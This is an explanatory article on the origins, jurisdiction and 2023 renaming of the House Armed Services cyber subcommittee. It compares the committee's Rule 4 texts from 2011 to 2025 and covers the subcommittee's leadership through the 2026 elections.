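# The House Armed Services Subcommittee on Cyber, Information Technologies, and Innovation: Origins, Jurisdiction and 2023 Renaming

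## The committee, its rules and the predecessor subcommittees, 2011 to 2020

The Subcommittee on Cyber, Information Technologies, and Innovation (the cyber subcommittee) is one of seven standing subcommittees of the US House Armed Services Committee, which writes the annual defense authorization bill and oversees the Department of Defense. It covers the department's work on cyber operations, artificial intelligence, information technology, and science and technology. The committee created it in February 2021 by splitting an older subcommittee in two, and gave it its present name in February 2023. Committee chairman Mike Rogers of Alabama named Don Bacon, a Nebraska Republican, to chair it for the two-year term that began in January 2025, according to the committee's press release *Rogers Welcomes Members to HASC for 119th Congress*.

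A single paragraph in the House Armed Services Committee's *Rules of the Committee on Armed Services* (2026), which the committee adopted on January 15, 2025, sets out the subcommittee's jurisdiction. The rules in earlier Congresses had similar paragraphs for the subcommittee's predecessors. Comparing them shows which subjects the committee moved each time it changed a subcommittee's title.

### The committee and its annual bill

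The Armed Services Committee dates from January 2, 1947, when the Legislative Reorganization Act of 1946 merged the House committees on Military Affairs and Naval Affairs. Its powers come from Rule X of the House, which divides subjects among the House's committees. The committee's *Second Semiannual Report on the Activities of the Committee on Armed Services* (2011) reproduces the rule's list of the committee's subjects: the common defense, the Department of Defense and the military services, scientific research in support of them, and about a dozen narrower matters.

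The committee also has jurisdiction over military intelligence, which it shares with the Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence. The House created the select committee in 1977 and gave it exclusive legislative jurisdiction over the Central Intelligence Agency. Most of the title changes between 2011 and 2019 concern which Armed Services subcommittee handles military intelligence.

The committee updates defense policy "primarily by drafting" the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) each year, according to AIP's *House Armed Services Committee*. The NDAA authorizes spending but does not provide it, because the House has left all appropriations to a separate committee since 1920. Adam Smith of Washington, the ranking member (the senior member of the minority party), told colleagues in January 2025 that the committee had finished the bill 64 years in a row. Each subcommittee proposes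 a portion of the text, known as a mark.

### How Rule 4 creates a subcommittee

The committee creates the cyber subcommittee and all its other subcommittees through its own rules, not by statute. It adopts new rules at its organizational meeting at the start of each Congress. Rule 4 names the subcommittees and lists the subjects each one covers, and any existing subcommittee left out of the new version ceases to exist.

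The House Armed Services Committee adopts its rules at its organizational meeting, in a vote that takes a few minutes. *Organizational Meeting for the 119th Congress* (2026), the committee's transcript of its January 2025 meeting, records Rogers presenting rules that he and Smith had developed jointly. Members' offices had received the text two days before. Nobody asked a question or offered an amendment, and the committee adopted the rules by voice vote. Any bargaining happens before the meeting. In 2003, the ranking Democrat, Ike Skelton, thanked chairman Duncan Hunter at the meeting for dropping an item from the draft that had been a "serious problem" for the minority, according to the committee's *Committee Organization* (2003). After adoption, the chairman has the rules printed in the official record of Congress. The Congressional Record (2017) printed that year's rules one day after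 the committee's vote.

The full House does not vote on the subcommittees' names or jurisdictions, though it can authorize how many there are. In 2003, the committee's Rule 4 cited a House resolution of January 7 that year as the authority for organizing the committee into six subcommittees. The committee was free to decide what those six would cover.

Rule 4 lists the subjects the full committee keeps for itself, such as ongoing military operations and acquisition policy, and the subjects it assigns to each subcommittee. The committee can therefore move a subject between the full committee and a subcommittee by amending the rule. The full committee keeps the right to act on any subject it has assigned. The 2019 and 2025 rules also require subcommittees to conduct oversight of their own subjects, a clause that is missing from Rule 4 in 2011, 2013, 2015 and 2017.

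Three terms in the subcommittee list have fixed meanings, which the House Armed Services Committee set out at the end of the rule's section on jurisdiction:

- "Policy" means "statutes, regulations, directives, and other institutional guidance."
- "Programs and accounts" means acquisition and modernization programs, the planning for their upkeep, and the related funding lines, from advanced development and prototypes through to procurement.
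- "Science and technology" means programs and funding lines for basic research, applied research, and advanced development that is not part of an acquisition program.

The terms determine what kind of control a subcommittee has. The Subcommittee on Tactical Air and Land Forces, for instance, has jurisdiction over "programs and accounts" for fighter aircraft and ground equipment but not over "policy" on them, so it oversees what the services buy. The Subcommittee on Readiness has jurisdiction over both for military training and bases. Two of the definitions include advanced development, and which one applies depends on whether the work belongs to an acquisition program. A prototype in a research laboratory falls under science and technology until a military service builds a purchasing program around it, when it moves to programs and accounts.

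The 2019 rules include these definitions, with the same wording as today, but the four earlier sets do not. Before 2019, Rule 4 used words like "policy" and "programs" loosely, and comparisons with later versions have to account for that.

### The Terrorism panel, 2003 to 2010

The line of predecessors begins on February 5, 2003, when the committee went from five subcommittees to six. Hunter called the new structure "mission oriented." Elizabeth G. Book reported in *House Armed Services panel reorganized* that he wanted subcommittees to follow military missions instead of traditional budget lines and to give more weight to unconventional threats. Curt Weldon, the vice chairman, wanted to streamline negotiations with the Senate Armed Services Committee.

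One new subcommittee was Terrorism, Unconventional Threats and Capabilities, chaired by Jim Saxton, a New Jersey Republican. In a statement from his office, Saxton said he had also been in the running to lead the House Resources Committee but chose the subcommittee because of the international situation. According to Book's figures, the new panel was small, with $7 billion in budget authority, compared with roughly $60 billion for Tactical Air and Land Forces and $45 billion for Strategic Forces.

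The panel's original jurisdiction, set out in the House Armed Services Committee's *Report of the Activities of the Committee on Armed Services* (2005), covered counter-terrorism and counter-proliferation (stopping the spread of weapons of mass destruction), special operations forces, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), information technology, force protection, and "related intelligence support." The panel therefore combined special operations, research and information technology from the start, although the text did not use the word "cyber."

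A subcommittee's remit in Rule 4 is an imperfect guide to its work, since the panel took up cyber even though its remit did not mention it. The House Armed Services Committee's *About the Subcommittee*, a web page from late 2010, describes almost the same remit under a Democratic chair, Loretta Sanchez of California, and lists a hearing on September 23, 2010 about how the military departments should organize for cyber operations.

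### Emerging Threats and Capabilities, 2011 to 2018

Republicans took the House majority in January 2011, and Howard "Buck" McKeon of California became chairman of the committee, which renamed the subcommittee Emerging Threats and Capabilities. Over the next four Congresses, the subcommittee's name gained, lost and regained the word "Intelligence." The name included the word whenever the subcommittee had jurisdiction over intelligence policy, and omitted it when the full committee kept that jurisdiction.

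| Congress | Adoption of rules | Title of the subcommittee | Subcommittee chair | Holder of intelligence policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112th | January 20, 2011 | Emerging Threats and Capabilities | Mac Thornberry (R) | Full committee |
| 113th | January 15, 2013 | Intelligence, Emerging Threats and Capabilities | Mac Thornberry (R) | Subcommittee |
| 114th | January 14, 2015 | Emerging Threats and Capabilities | Joe Wilson (R) | Full committee |
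| 115th | January 12, 2017 | Emerging Threats and Capabilities | Elise Stefanik (R) | Full committee |
| 116th | January 24, 2019 | Intelligence and Emerging Threats and Capabilities | James Langevin (D) | Subcommittee |

Wikipedia gives the panel one name from the 113th Congress through the 116th. The rules of 2015 and 2017 contradict it.

The 2011 text changed the panel's jurisdiction as well as its name. The House Armed Services Committee now described the panel's field as "defense-wide and joint enabling activities and programs," meaning work that supports all the services and belongs to none of them. The list of subjects was longer than in 2003. It replaced DARPA with general "science and technology policy and programs" and added homeland defense and consequence management (the military's part in dealing with the aftermath of an attack or disaster). It ended with a catch-all for "other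 enabling programs and activities," such as cyber operations, strategic communications and information operations (efforts to influence or disrupt what an adversary knows, believes and decides). Force protection policy was now on the full committee's list.

When the House Armed Services Committee announced on its website that Thornberry would lead the renamed panel, with Langevin as ranking member, it reused the old description, which included DARPA and force protection. On force protection, that description conflicts with the rules adopted that January, which take precedence.

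In 2011 the full committee was responsible for intelligence policy, the Subcommittee on Strategic Forces was responsible for national intelligence programs, and Emerging Threats had only the "related intelligence support" it had inherited from the Terrorism panel. The House Armed Services Committee's *Rules of the Committee on Armed Services* (2013) moved intelligence policy from the full committee to Emerging Threats, which also gained national intelligence programs and the parts of the Defense Department that belong to the intelligence community. Strategic Forces kept the intelligence programs that operate in space.

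McKeon, the chairman, described the change in the same way. According to Inside Defense, he told members that the subcommittee's jurisdiction "remains relatively unchanged except for the addition of intelligence policy" and the associated programs. The texts support this, since the list of enabling activities, including cyber operations, matches the 2011 list word for word. The transfer of intelligence work therefore explains the 2013 title, but McKeon's account does not include a reason for the transfer.

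In January 2015 the committee reversed the transfer and moved intelligence policy to the full committee. Thornberry, who had chaired the subcommittee while it held intelligence, became chairman of the full committee the same month. The House Armed Services Committee's *Rules of the Committee on Armed Services* for the 114th Congress moved the 2013 sentence on intelligence, nearly unaltered, from the subcommittee's paragraph to the full committee's responsibilities. The subcommittee dropped "Intelligence" from its title and kept its other responsibilities. The rules contain no explanation for the change, though Thornberry may have wanted to keep a subject he knew. Defense Daily's *House Armed Services Committee Tweaks Subcommittee Jurisdiction, Welcomes 15 New Members* treated the meeting as a round of adjustments, including the move of nuclear nonproliferation work to Strategic Forces.

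The 2017 rules kept this arrangement but gave Emerging Threats the Cooperative Threat Reduction program, which helps other countries secure or destroy weapons of mass destruction (House Armed Services Committee, 2017). The full committee had held jurisdiction over the program under the 2011 and 2013 rules, and Strategic Forces had held it under the 2015 rules. No subcommittee's title changed because of these moves. Cyber operations were still in the catch-all at the end, where they had been since 2011.

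### The 2019 rules

Democrats won back the House in the 2018 elections, and Smith became chairman of the full committee. As in 2013, the House Armed Services Committee's *Rules of the Committee on Armed Services* (2019) moved intelligence down to the subcommittee and added "Intelligence" to its title, this time followed by "and" instead of a comma.

The rest of the paragraph was new, because the committee had redrafted the whole of Rule 4. It cut the number of subcommittees from seven to six by abolishing the Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations, which had never had power to legislate, and described most of the others in the newly defined terms. For the Emerging Threats subcommittee, a list of subjects replaced the phrase about "enabling activities," and each subject covered policy as well as programs and accounts. Military intelligence and national intelligence headed the list. The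 committee kept special operations, counter-terrorism and counter-proliferation, added "other sensitive military operations," and dropped homeland defense, consequence management and strategic communications.

The 2017 text had mentioned cyber operations only once, as an example within a catch-all item. The House Armed Services Committee now listed cyber security, cyber operations and cyber forces as separate subjects, alongside information technology and information operations. A new parenthesis after science and technology added defense-wide research, development, testing and evaluation, except missile defense. Artificial intelligence does not appear in Rule 4 that year.

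It is hard to judge how much power this added. The subcommittee could probably have done most of the same cyber work under the old wording, because the list of 2011 to 2017 began with the open-ended words "to include," and the Terrorism panel had held its cyber hearing in 2010 when its remit did not mention cyber. The clearer change is that the committee had come to treat cyber as a field in its own right, with its own policy and funding. The 2019 text did expand the subcommittee's power by giving it intelligence, a subject that the full committee had held for the previous four years.

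Langevin, a Rhode Island Democrat who had been ranking member since 2011, chaired the panel throughout the 116th Congress, with Stefanik as ranking member. The House Armed Services Committee's late-2020 web page, *About the Subcommittee*, lists the same pair and the same remit. By then, one subcommittee was responsible for military intelligence, special operations, cyber forces and most defense-wide research. The committee divided that work in February 2021, when Smith and Langevin used the House Armed Services Committee Democrats' *Smith, Langevin Announce New Subcommittee for the 117th Congress* to announce a separate panel for cyber and technology.

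## The 2021 split that created the cyber subcommittee

On February 3, 2021, the House Armed Services Committee adopted rules for the 117th Congress that replaced the Emerging Threats subcommittee with two panels. Langevin became chair of the Subcommittee on Cyber, Innovative Technologies, and Information Systems, and Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, became chair of the Subcommittee on Intelligence and Special Operations. A committee spokeswoman confirmed in FCW's *HASC adds cybersecurity subcommittee* that the two would divide the old panel's portfolio.

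The committee presented the change as the creation of two subcommittees. The list of press releases from the House Armed Services Committee (2021) includes one for each panel, both dated February 3 and both announcing a "new subcommittee." Defense One's *House Lawmakers Split Oversight of Cyber, Intel* also covered the dissolution of the old subcommittee.

### The stated reasons

In their joint statement for the House Armed Services Committee, Smith and Langevin credited the Emerging Threats subcommittee with advancing cyber and artificial intelligence capabilities, funding defense research, and helping the Pentagon recruit and keep scientists and engineers. They also praised the NDAA for fiscal year 2021 as a landmark in cybersecurity law. They argued that "a more targeted focus" would achieve even more, because technology was advancing so fast.

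Smith and Gallego made a similar case for the other panel, with more emphasis on capacity. In a statement that Defense One quoted, they wrote that the committee oversees the largest federal agency and that each subcommittee needs enough time and staff to do so rigorously. Langevin also mentioned staff to Federal News Network, and said that Smith had wanted "more scope and depth" on these issues. Rule 4 assigns subjects but does not provide for staff, so the new rule could not add staff by itself.

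The workload had grown. Congress put more than 70 cyber provisions into the 2021 NDAA, according to Federal News Network, enough to need a separate cyber title. In September 2020, a bipartisan committee task force on the future of defense had urged the Pentagon to retire older weapons and spend more on cyber and artificial intelligence, C4ISRNET reported.

The split also came roughly two months after the discovery of the SolarWinds breach, in which Russian hackers exploited a company's network management software to get into much of the federal government, including parts of the Pentagon. Smith and Langevin did not mention the breach in their announcement, and the reasons they gave would have applied without it. The breach more clearly affected members' interest. Langevin said in The Hill's *Langevin hopeful new Armed Services panel will shine new spotlight on cybersecurity* that the new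 panel's roster had filled faster than any other subcommittee's, and that members not on it were asking for SolarWinds briefings.

### Langevin's agenda and the first ranking members

Langevin planned to start with a briefing on SolarWinds and hold a public hearing later. The longer agenda that he described to Federal News Network was mostly about how the Pentagon organizes and equips its cyber forces:

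- **Size of the force.** The Cyber Mission Force had 133 teams. Langevin thought the national mission teams, the smallest group, probably needed to grow as the military did more to disrupt attackers outside its own networks.
- **Leadership.** One officer, General Paul Nakasone, led both US Cyber Command, which conducts military cyber operations, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects intelligence. Langevin opposed separating the jobs for the time being, because he wanted one person to balance intelligence against operations.
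- **Cloud computing.** Litigation had stalled the JEDI contract for a general-purpose Pentagon cloud. Langevin wanted a single cloud and opposed breaking the contract up among several vendors.
- **Artificial intelligence.** He wanted to keep turning recommendations of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence into law.

In his interview with The Hill, he added supply chain security and more research and development. Two of his other projects were bills to create a cyber diplomacy office at the State Department and a Bureau of Cyber Statistics at the Commerce Department. He could sponsor both as a member of the House, but they fell outside his subcommittee's jurisdiction, which was limited to the Department of Defense.

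Stefanik, who had been ranking member of the Emerging Threats subcommittee, took the same position on the cyber subcommittee, so both of the old panel's leaders moved to the cyber side of the split. She held the post only briefly. When House Republicans removed Liz Cheney as conference chair and elected Stefanik, Mike Rogers, then the full committee's ranking member, replaced Stefanik with Jim Banks of Indiana, Inside Defense reported. Banks, who had co-chaired the task force on the future of defense, was ranking member when the subcommittee produced its first mark in July 2021.

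### The 2019 and 2021 rules compared

The 2019 paragraph on the Emerging Threats subcommittee listed 13 subjects. *Rules of the Committee on Armed Services for the 117th Congress* (2021), adopted by the committee and printed in the Congressional Record, lists all 13 in the same order but divides them between two subcommittees. The first seven, ending with "special operations forces," went to Gallego's panel. The other six, starting with "cyber security," went to Langevin's, which also gained four new subjects.

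| Subjects in Rule 4 | 2019 rules | 2021 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Military and national intelligence; special operations forces and other sensitive operations; work against terrorism, proliferation and weapons of mass destruction | Emerging Threats: policy, programs and accounts | Intelligence and Special Operations: policy, programs and accounts |
| Cyber security; cyber operations; cyber forces; information technology; information operations; science and technology | Emerging Threats: policy, programs and accounts | Cyber subcommittee: policy, programs and accounts |
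| Artificial intelligence | Not named | Cyber subcommittee: policy, programs and accounts |
| Acquisition of computer software; electromagnetic spectrum; electromagnetic warfare | Not assigned by name to a subcommittee | Cyber subcommittee: policy only |

Of the committee rules compared here, which date from 2011 onward, the 2021 rules are the first to name artificial intelligence. Members already knew the subject, and Smith and Langevin had praised the old panel's work on it, but naming it still extended the subcommittee's reach. Under Rule 4, "science and technology" covers work only up to the start of an acquisition program. The old panel clearly had jurisdiction over artificial intelligence research, but it would have had to rely on a broader heading, such as information technology, to oversee a system that a military service was already buying. The new panel could claim jurisdiction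 over both directly.

Its authority over the other three additions is narrower. The electromagnetic spectrum is the range of frequencies that radios, radars and wireless networks use, and electromagnetic warfare is the effort to use those frequencies and deny them to an enemy, for instance by jamming. Congress had been pressing the Pentagon on both. General John Hyten, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said in January 2021 that lawmakers had intervened to revive the work, according to C4ISRNET. But the committee gave the cyber subcommittee authority only over policy on these subjects, while the Subcommittee on Tactical Air and Land Forces kept the programs and accounts for electronic warfare aircraft.

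The full committee kept "acquisition and industrial base policy" on its list of exclusive subjects, with no exception for software, but the same rule gave software acquisition policy to the cyber subcommittee. The specific assignment presumably prevails over the general one in daily work. The overlap may matter little, since the full committee can take up any subject it has assigned to a subcommittee.

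The committee changed almost nothing else. It kept its 2019 list of exclusive subjects and, apart from a hyphen, the 2019 paragraphs on the other five subcommittees.

The press release and the adopted rule differ on space research. In the release, the House Armed Services Committee gave the cyber subcommittee defense-wide research and development "except Missile Defense and Space." The rule repeats the 2019 exception, which covers only missile defense. Under the text of the rule, a space research project run by a defense-wide agency such as DARPA belonged to the cyber subcommittee, although the Subcommittee on Strategic Forces handled space policy and the military services' space programs. The rule takes precedence, but the release's version spread further, appearing in Defense One and in Breaking Defense's *Ranking Member, House Subcommittee on Cyber, Innovative Technologies, and Information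 Systems (CITI)* (2021), a profile of Stefanik from two months after the rule was adopted.

Information operations caused similar confusion. The release lists "Information Technology, Systems, and Operations," which could mean computer operations, and Smith and Gallego spoke of disinformation attacks when they announced the intelligence panel. Defense One inferred that disinformation would fall under Gallego. The rule assigned information operations to the cyber subcommittee, and Stefanik listed the subject among its responsibilities in a statement summarized in the Adirondack Daily Enterprise's *Stefanik named to two Armed Services subcommittees* (2021). The committee moved information operations out of the cyber subcommittee two years later.

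Smith and Langevin called their panel a "new, seventh subcommittee." The committee also had seven subcommittees in 2017, but one of them, Oversight and Investigations, could not draft legislation. The 2021 rules therefore restored the old total and raised the number of subcommittees that could draft legislation from six to seven.

The texts only partly support the argument for focus. The predecessor subcommittee had 13 subjects, while Gallego's panel had seven and Langevin's had ten. Counting phrases is a crude measure of work, and some of the additions overlap with subjects already on the list, but on the cyber side the committee replaced many of the subjects it had removed with new ones.

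### Scattered oversight and the Solarium proposal

The new subcommittee sharpened the House Armed Services Committee's focus on cyber but did not reduce the number of other committees with a claim to the subject. In an interview the year before the split, Langevin told FCW that "some 80" committees and subcommittees in Congress asserted some jurisdiction over cyber, and that Congress needed to streamline them. In *The Cyberspace Solarium Commission's Mandate to Fix Congressional Oversight*, Cordero and Thaw (2020) reported at least 56 cybersecurity hearings in at least 17 committees during the 115th Congress. The figure of 17 covers committees that held hearings, while Langevin's covers every panel with a claim.

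The House Homeland Security Committee announced the leaders of its own cybersecurity subcommittee on the day of the split (*Committee Action*, 2021). That panel oversees the Department of Homeland Security's cyber work, including the exchange of threat information with private companies that run critical infrastructure. The SolarWinds hack fell within both subcommittees' jurisdictions because the hackers had entered both the Defense and Homeland Security departments. A week after the split, The Washington Times (2021) reported that the intelligence, armed services and homeland security committees were competing to review the government's response.

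The best-known remedy came from the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had set up in 2018 to devise a national cyber strategy. Langevin was one of four members of Congress among its 14 commissioners. In its March 2020 report, the commission proposed a permanent select committee on cybersecurity in the House and a select committee in the Senate. It modeled them on the two intelligence committees that Congress created after investigations in the 1970s traced abuses by the intelligence agencies partly to poor oversight. The new committees would write legislation, authorize spending, issue subpoenas and oversee national cyber strategy. Chairs and ranking members of other committees with a stake in cybersecurity would sit on them ex officio, and members would be exempt from term limits so that they could build expertise.

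The Emerging Threats subcommittee held a hearing on the commission's recommendations on July 30, 2020. Congress then wrote more than two dozen of them into the NDAA for fiscal year 2021, including the creation of a national cyber director at the White House, but it did not create the proposed select committees.

The 2021 split was compatible with this proposal and did not substitute for it, because the commission expressly left alone whatever the Armed Services Committees already oversaw, including military activities under Title 10 of the US Code, the body of law on the armed forces. A House select committee would have dealt mainly with civilian agencies and the private sector, and the cyber subcommittee would have kept its oversight of cyber forces and operations. The split also left Langevin's count of 80 cyber panels unchanged, since one Armed Services subcommittee covered cyber before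 it and one did afterward. The Washington Times reported that Mike Gallagher, a Wisconsin Republican who co-chaired the commission and sat on the Armed Services Committee, was still calling for the select committees a week after the split.

The two reforms differed most in difficulty. The Armed Services Committee could split a subcommittee by amending its own rules. Creating select committees would probably have required Congress to reorganize its existing committees, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Cyberspace Solarium Commission* (2020) noted, and those committees stood to lose jurisdiction. Cordero and Thaw expected "entrenched institutional resistance" and suggested a temporary joint committee as a first step. As they predicted, the resistance persisted. Ma (2025), in *2025 Annual Report on Implementation*, a review for the project that continues the commission's work, found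 that Congress had "shown no appetite" for consolidation in either chamber.

### How the Senate divides the same work

Four years earlier, in January 2017, Senate Armed Services Committee Chairman John McCain had established a Subcommittee on Cybersecurity, partly in response to Russian hacking during the 2016 election, according to Nextgov's *Rounds to Lead Senate Armed Services Cyber Panel* (2017). Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, was its first chairman and holds the post again in the 119th Congress.

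The Senate panel is narrower than its House counterpart. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Subcommittees*, a description from the 118th Congress, lists the Cybersecurity subcommittee's areas as cyber forces and capabilities, Cyber Command, information technology research, and the Pentagon's chief information officers. A separate Subcommittee on Emerging Threats and Capabilities covers science and technology, DARPA and information operations, along with intelligence and special operations. A third subcommittee, on readiness, handles acquisition policy and non-cyber information technology management. The description does not name artificial intelligence, the electromagnetic spectrum or electronic warfare under any of the three.

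The House therefore combined in one subcommittee the work that the Senate divides among at least three. This helps with a subject like artificial intelligence, where research, software purchasing and military use are hard to separate. It also means that the two chambers' panels have jurisdictions that do not match when they negotiate the final NDAA, which was one of Curt Weldon's concerns in the 2003 reorganization. The old Emerging Threats subcommittee's jurisdiction had been closer to that of the Senate panel of the same name, except that it also covered cyber.

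The split brought the House closer to the Senate's arrangement for overseeing intelligence, including its main drawback. The Senate committee assigns Cyber Command to its Cybersecurity subcommittee and the NSA to Emerging Threats, although one officer leads both organizations. Before 2021, a single House subcommittee oversaw both cyber forces and national intelligence. Afterward, the cyber subcommittee oversaw the forces and Gallego's subcommittee oversaw intelligence, so neither could weigh one against the other as Langevin wanted Nakasone to do. The 2021 rules offer some ways around this. Any member of the full committee may take part in a subcommittee's hearings without a vote, and the chair may appoint a temporary panel, for six months at a time, on matters that cross subcommittee lines. Such a panel can take testimony but cannot legislate.

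## The 2023 renaming and what has stood since

Republicans won the House in November 2022, and Mike Rogers became chairman of the Armed Services Committee. On February 2, 2023, the committee adopted rules for the 118th Congress that renamed the Subcommittee on Cyber, Innovative Technologies, and Information Systems. It became the Subcommittee on Cyber, Information Technologies, and Innovation. The rules also removed one subject, information operations, from its jurisdiction.

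When Rogers announced his subcommittee chairs on January 25, Military Times still used the cyber panel's 2021 title in listing Mike Gallagher of Wisconsin as its chair. Members' offices received the draft rules on January 31, so Rogers and ranking member Adam Smith had agreed on the new title by then. They may have agreed on it earlier, since the old title remained official until the committee voted.

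### The meeting of February 2, 2023

The House Armed Services Committee met for 19 minutes, from 9:02 to 9:21 a.m., according to the official transcript, *Organizational Meeting for the 118th Congress* (2023). Rogers and Smith spent much of that time introducing 17 new members. The committee then approved its rules, security procedures, oversight plan and staff.

Rogers told members that he and Smith had developed the rules together. He asked for questions and then for amendments, and nobody offered either. Rob Wittman of Virginia, the vice chair, moved to adopt the rules, and the committee did so by voice vote. No one mentioned the cyber subcommittee. The closest references were in the opening remarks, where Rogers said that China was already fielding technologies US forces lacked and Smith called technology "crucial to what happens on the battlefield."

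Rogers was proud that the committee adopted its rules without debate. He said other committees were "fighting like cats and dogs" over theirs, while Armed Services had not had an amendment or a discussion in any of his 11 Congresses. Settling the rules beforehand keeps meetings short, but the public sees only the outcome of the negotiation and not the arguments, so anyone who wants to know what changed in 2023 has to compare the texts of the rules.

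### The 2021 and 2023 rules compared

The Congressional Record's *Rules of the Committee on Armed Services for the 118th Congress* (2023) differs from the 2021 version in only a few places in Rule 4.

| Subject in Rule 4 | 2021 rules | 2023 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Information operations | Cyber subcommittee | Intelligence and Special Operations, as "information operations policy" |
| Military information support operations | Not named | Intelligence and Special Operations |
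| Security cooperation | Full committee, except activities related to special operations | Intelligence and Special Operations |
| Civilian and contract workforce | Readiness | Military Personnel |
| Interagency reform | Full committee | Not named |
| The cyber subcommittee's other nine subjects | Cyber subcommittee | Cyber subcommittee, in the same words |

For the cyber subcommittee, the committee deleted two words, "information operations," and changed nothing else in the description of its jurisdiction.

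The Intelligence and Special Operations subcommittee, also created by the 2021 split, gained more than the cyber subcommittee lost. Its list of subjects grew from seven to ten, while the cyber subcommittee's shrank from ten to nine. The additions included military information support operations, formerly called psychological operations, which use messages to influence what foreign audiences think and do. They also included security cooperation, the Pentagon's work with foreign militaries, such as training and equipping them, which had been reserved for the full committee.

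Rogers and Smith did not explain the transfer at the meeting. One plausible reason is that special operations forces supply most of the military's specialists in psychological operations, so the change put influence work and the people who do much of it under one subcommittee. It also matched the Senate, where one Armed Services subcommittee covers information operations, intelligence and special operations. The transfer put disinformation under the intelligence panel, where Defense One had mistakenly inferred in 2021 that it would go.

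In 2021 the cyber subcommittee had jurisdiction over "policy and programs and accounts related to" information operations. When the committee transferred the subject to the intelligence subcommittee in 2023, it kept that phrase but followed it with "information operations policy." If the extra word "policy" limits the transfer, no subcommittee holds information operations programs by name, and they fall to the full committee. More likely, the drafters meant to transfer the whole subject and added the word by mistake.

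The cyber subcommittee can still oversee some influence operations after the transfer. If Cyber Command broke into a foreign propaganda outfit's network to shut it down, that would be a cyber operation, which the subcommittee still oversees, and arguably an information operation too.

Under the 2021 rules printed in the Congressional Record, any subcommittee chair could appoint a task force to take testimony on a subject for up to three months, if the full committee's chair agreed. The 2023 rules allow only the full committee's chair to appoint task forces. This is a small loss for the cyber subcommittee, because its chair can still hold hearings on any subject in its jurisdiction.

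### Why the name changed

Rogers and Smith gave no reason for the new name at the meeting, and the rules do not include one. The explanations below are inferences.

The 2021 title should shorten to CITIS, but people dropped the S from the start. Defense One called the panel "CITI" in its February 2021 report on the split. The initials of the 2023 title, Cyber, Information Technologies, and Innovation, spell CITI exactly.

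The new title also describes the jurisdiction somewhat better, since Rule 4 assigns the panel "information technology," not "information systems." "Innovation" is not in the list of subjects, and neither was "innovative technologies," the phrase it replaced. The word may have signaled what the new majority wanted to emphasize. On March 23, 2023, the subcommittee held a hearing titled "Science, Technology, and Innovation at the Department of Defense," according to the House Armed Services Committee calendar. But the old title had a similar emphasis, and the new word gave the panel no new authority.

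The 2023 renaming seems only weakly connected to the subcommittee's loss of information operations, although the committee made both changes on the same day. "Information Systems" in the old title refers to computers and networks, which the subcommittee kept, and the new title still contains the word "Information." The committee could have made either change without the other. From 2011 to 2019, by contrast, a change in the predecessor's title was a reliable sign that the committee had moved intelligence policy.

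### Where the old name survives

Both parties were using the new name by March 2023. That month, Democrats on the House Armed Services Committee announced Jared Golden of Maine as the vice ranking member of "Cyber, Information Technologies, and Innovation."

The old name still appears in places. AIP's guide to the committee gives the 2021 title in the present tense, probably because the guide predates the change or nobody has updated that line. One page on the House Armed Services Committee Democrats' website uses the new name in the main menu and the old one in a list for filtering hearings. The filter covers hearings back to 2016, so the old title probably labels those held in 2021 and 2022.

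Press coverage from January 2023 is more confusing because it describes Gallagher as the incoming chair of a subcommittee that the committee renamed before he held a hearing. The new title is correct for anything after February 2, 2023.

### Leadership since 2023

James Langevin, the first chair, did not run for re-election in 2022. Jim Banks, the subcommittee's ranking member, might have expected to succeed him when Republicans took the majority, but Rogers had Banks and Gallagher swap subcommittees. Military Times reported that Gallagher had been the senior Republican on the Military Personnel subcommittee, which Banks now chaired.

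Gallagher's background suited the post. He had co-chaired the Cyberspace Solarium Commission and was about to chair the House's new select committee on China. The ranking member was Ro Khanna, a California Democrat whose district includes part of Silicon Valley. When the subcommittee passed its portion of the NDAA for fiscal year 2024, Gallagher praised Khanna's "collaborative spirit," according to a press release carried by WisPolitics.

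Gallagher resigned from the House in April 2024, and Don Bacon of Nebraska succeeded him as subcommittee chair. Bacon, a retired Air Force brigadier general, had started that Congress leading a temporary panel on service members' quality of life. Rogers kept him as chair for the 119th Congress, and Khanna remained ranking member.

The House Armed Services Committee roster for the 119th Congress lists ten Republicans and nine Democrats on the subcommittee. Elise Stefanik, its first ranking member in 2021, is among the Republicans.

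### The 2025 rules as a renewal

On January 15, 2025, the committee kept the cyber subcommittee's title and jurisdiction word for word for the 119th Congress. In every earlier Congress from 2013 on, it had changed the title or the jurisdiction of the subcommittee or its predecessor, and usually both. Even in 2017, when Emerging Threats kept its title, it gained jurisdiction over the Cooperative Threat Reduction program.

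The committee barely changed the other subcommittees either. It kept the full committee's list of exclusive subjects and the definitions of "policy," "programs and accounts," and "science and technology." Its only revision to the subcommittees' jurisdictions was in the Military Personnel paragraph, where it specified that the panel's authority over the Pentagon's civilian employees and contractors concerns policies, hiring and management. The drafters evidently started from the previous text, since the printed edition's table of contents still calls the document the rules for the 118th Congress.

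Continuity in leadership is one likely explanation, because Rogers and Smith negotiated the rules in both years and Republicans held the majority throughout. Neither will be true in 2027.

### Prospects for 2027

Democrats won the House in November 2026. By November 22 they had secured at least 258 of the 435 seats, the largest majority since 1992, according to PBS News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats* (2026). The cyber subcommittee will continue past early January only if the committee includes it in the next Congress's rules. The committee has adopted its rules between January 15 and February 3 in each of the last four Congresses.

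Smith is the likely chairman. The day before the election, Popli (2026) described him in *Why a Top House Democrat Now Supports Impeaching Trump and Hegseth* as set to take the post if Democrats won. Sampson (2026) reported in *Congressman calls for tougher Pentagon oversight in bid for committee chair* that he was formally seeking it by November 4.

Smith will negotiate the rules with a new counterpart. House Republicans limit a member to six years as the senior Republican on a committee, and Rogers has reached that limit. He had planned to ask for a waiver, but Yaffee (2026), in *Mike Rogers will not 'pursue a waiver' to remain ranking Republican*, quoted him in November as saying, "I don't want the position."

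The cyber subcommittee's leadership will change too. Bacon was still on the committee in September, when he criticized Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's treatment of senior officers in Raw Story's *Republican sounds off on Pete Hegseth's latest military downsizing plans* (2026). The chair will pass to a Democrat, and Republicans need a new ranking member because Bacon did not run for re-election.

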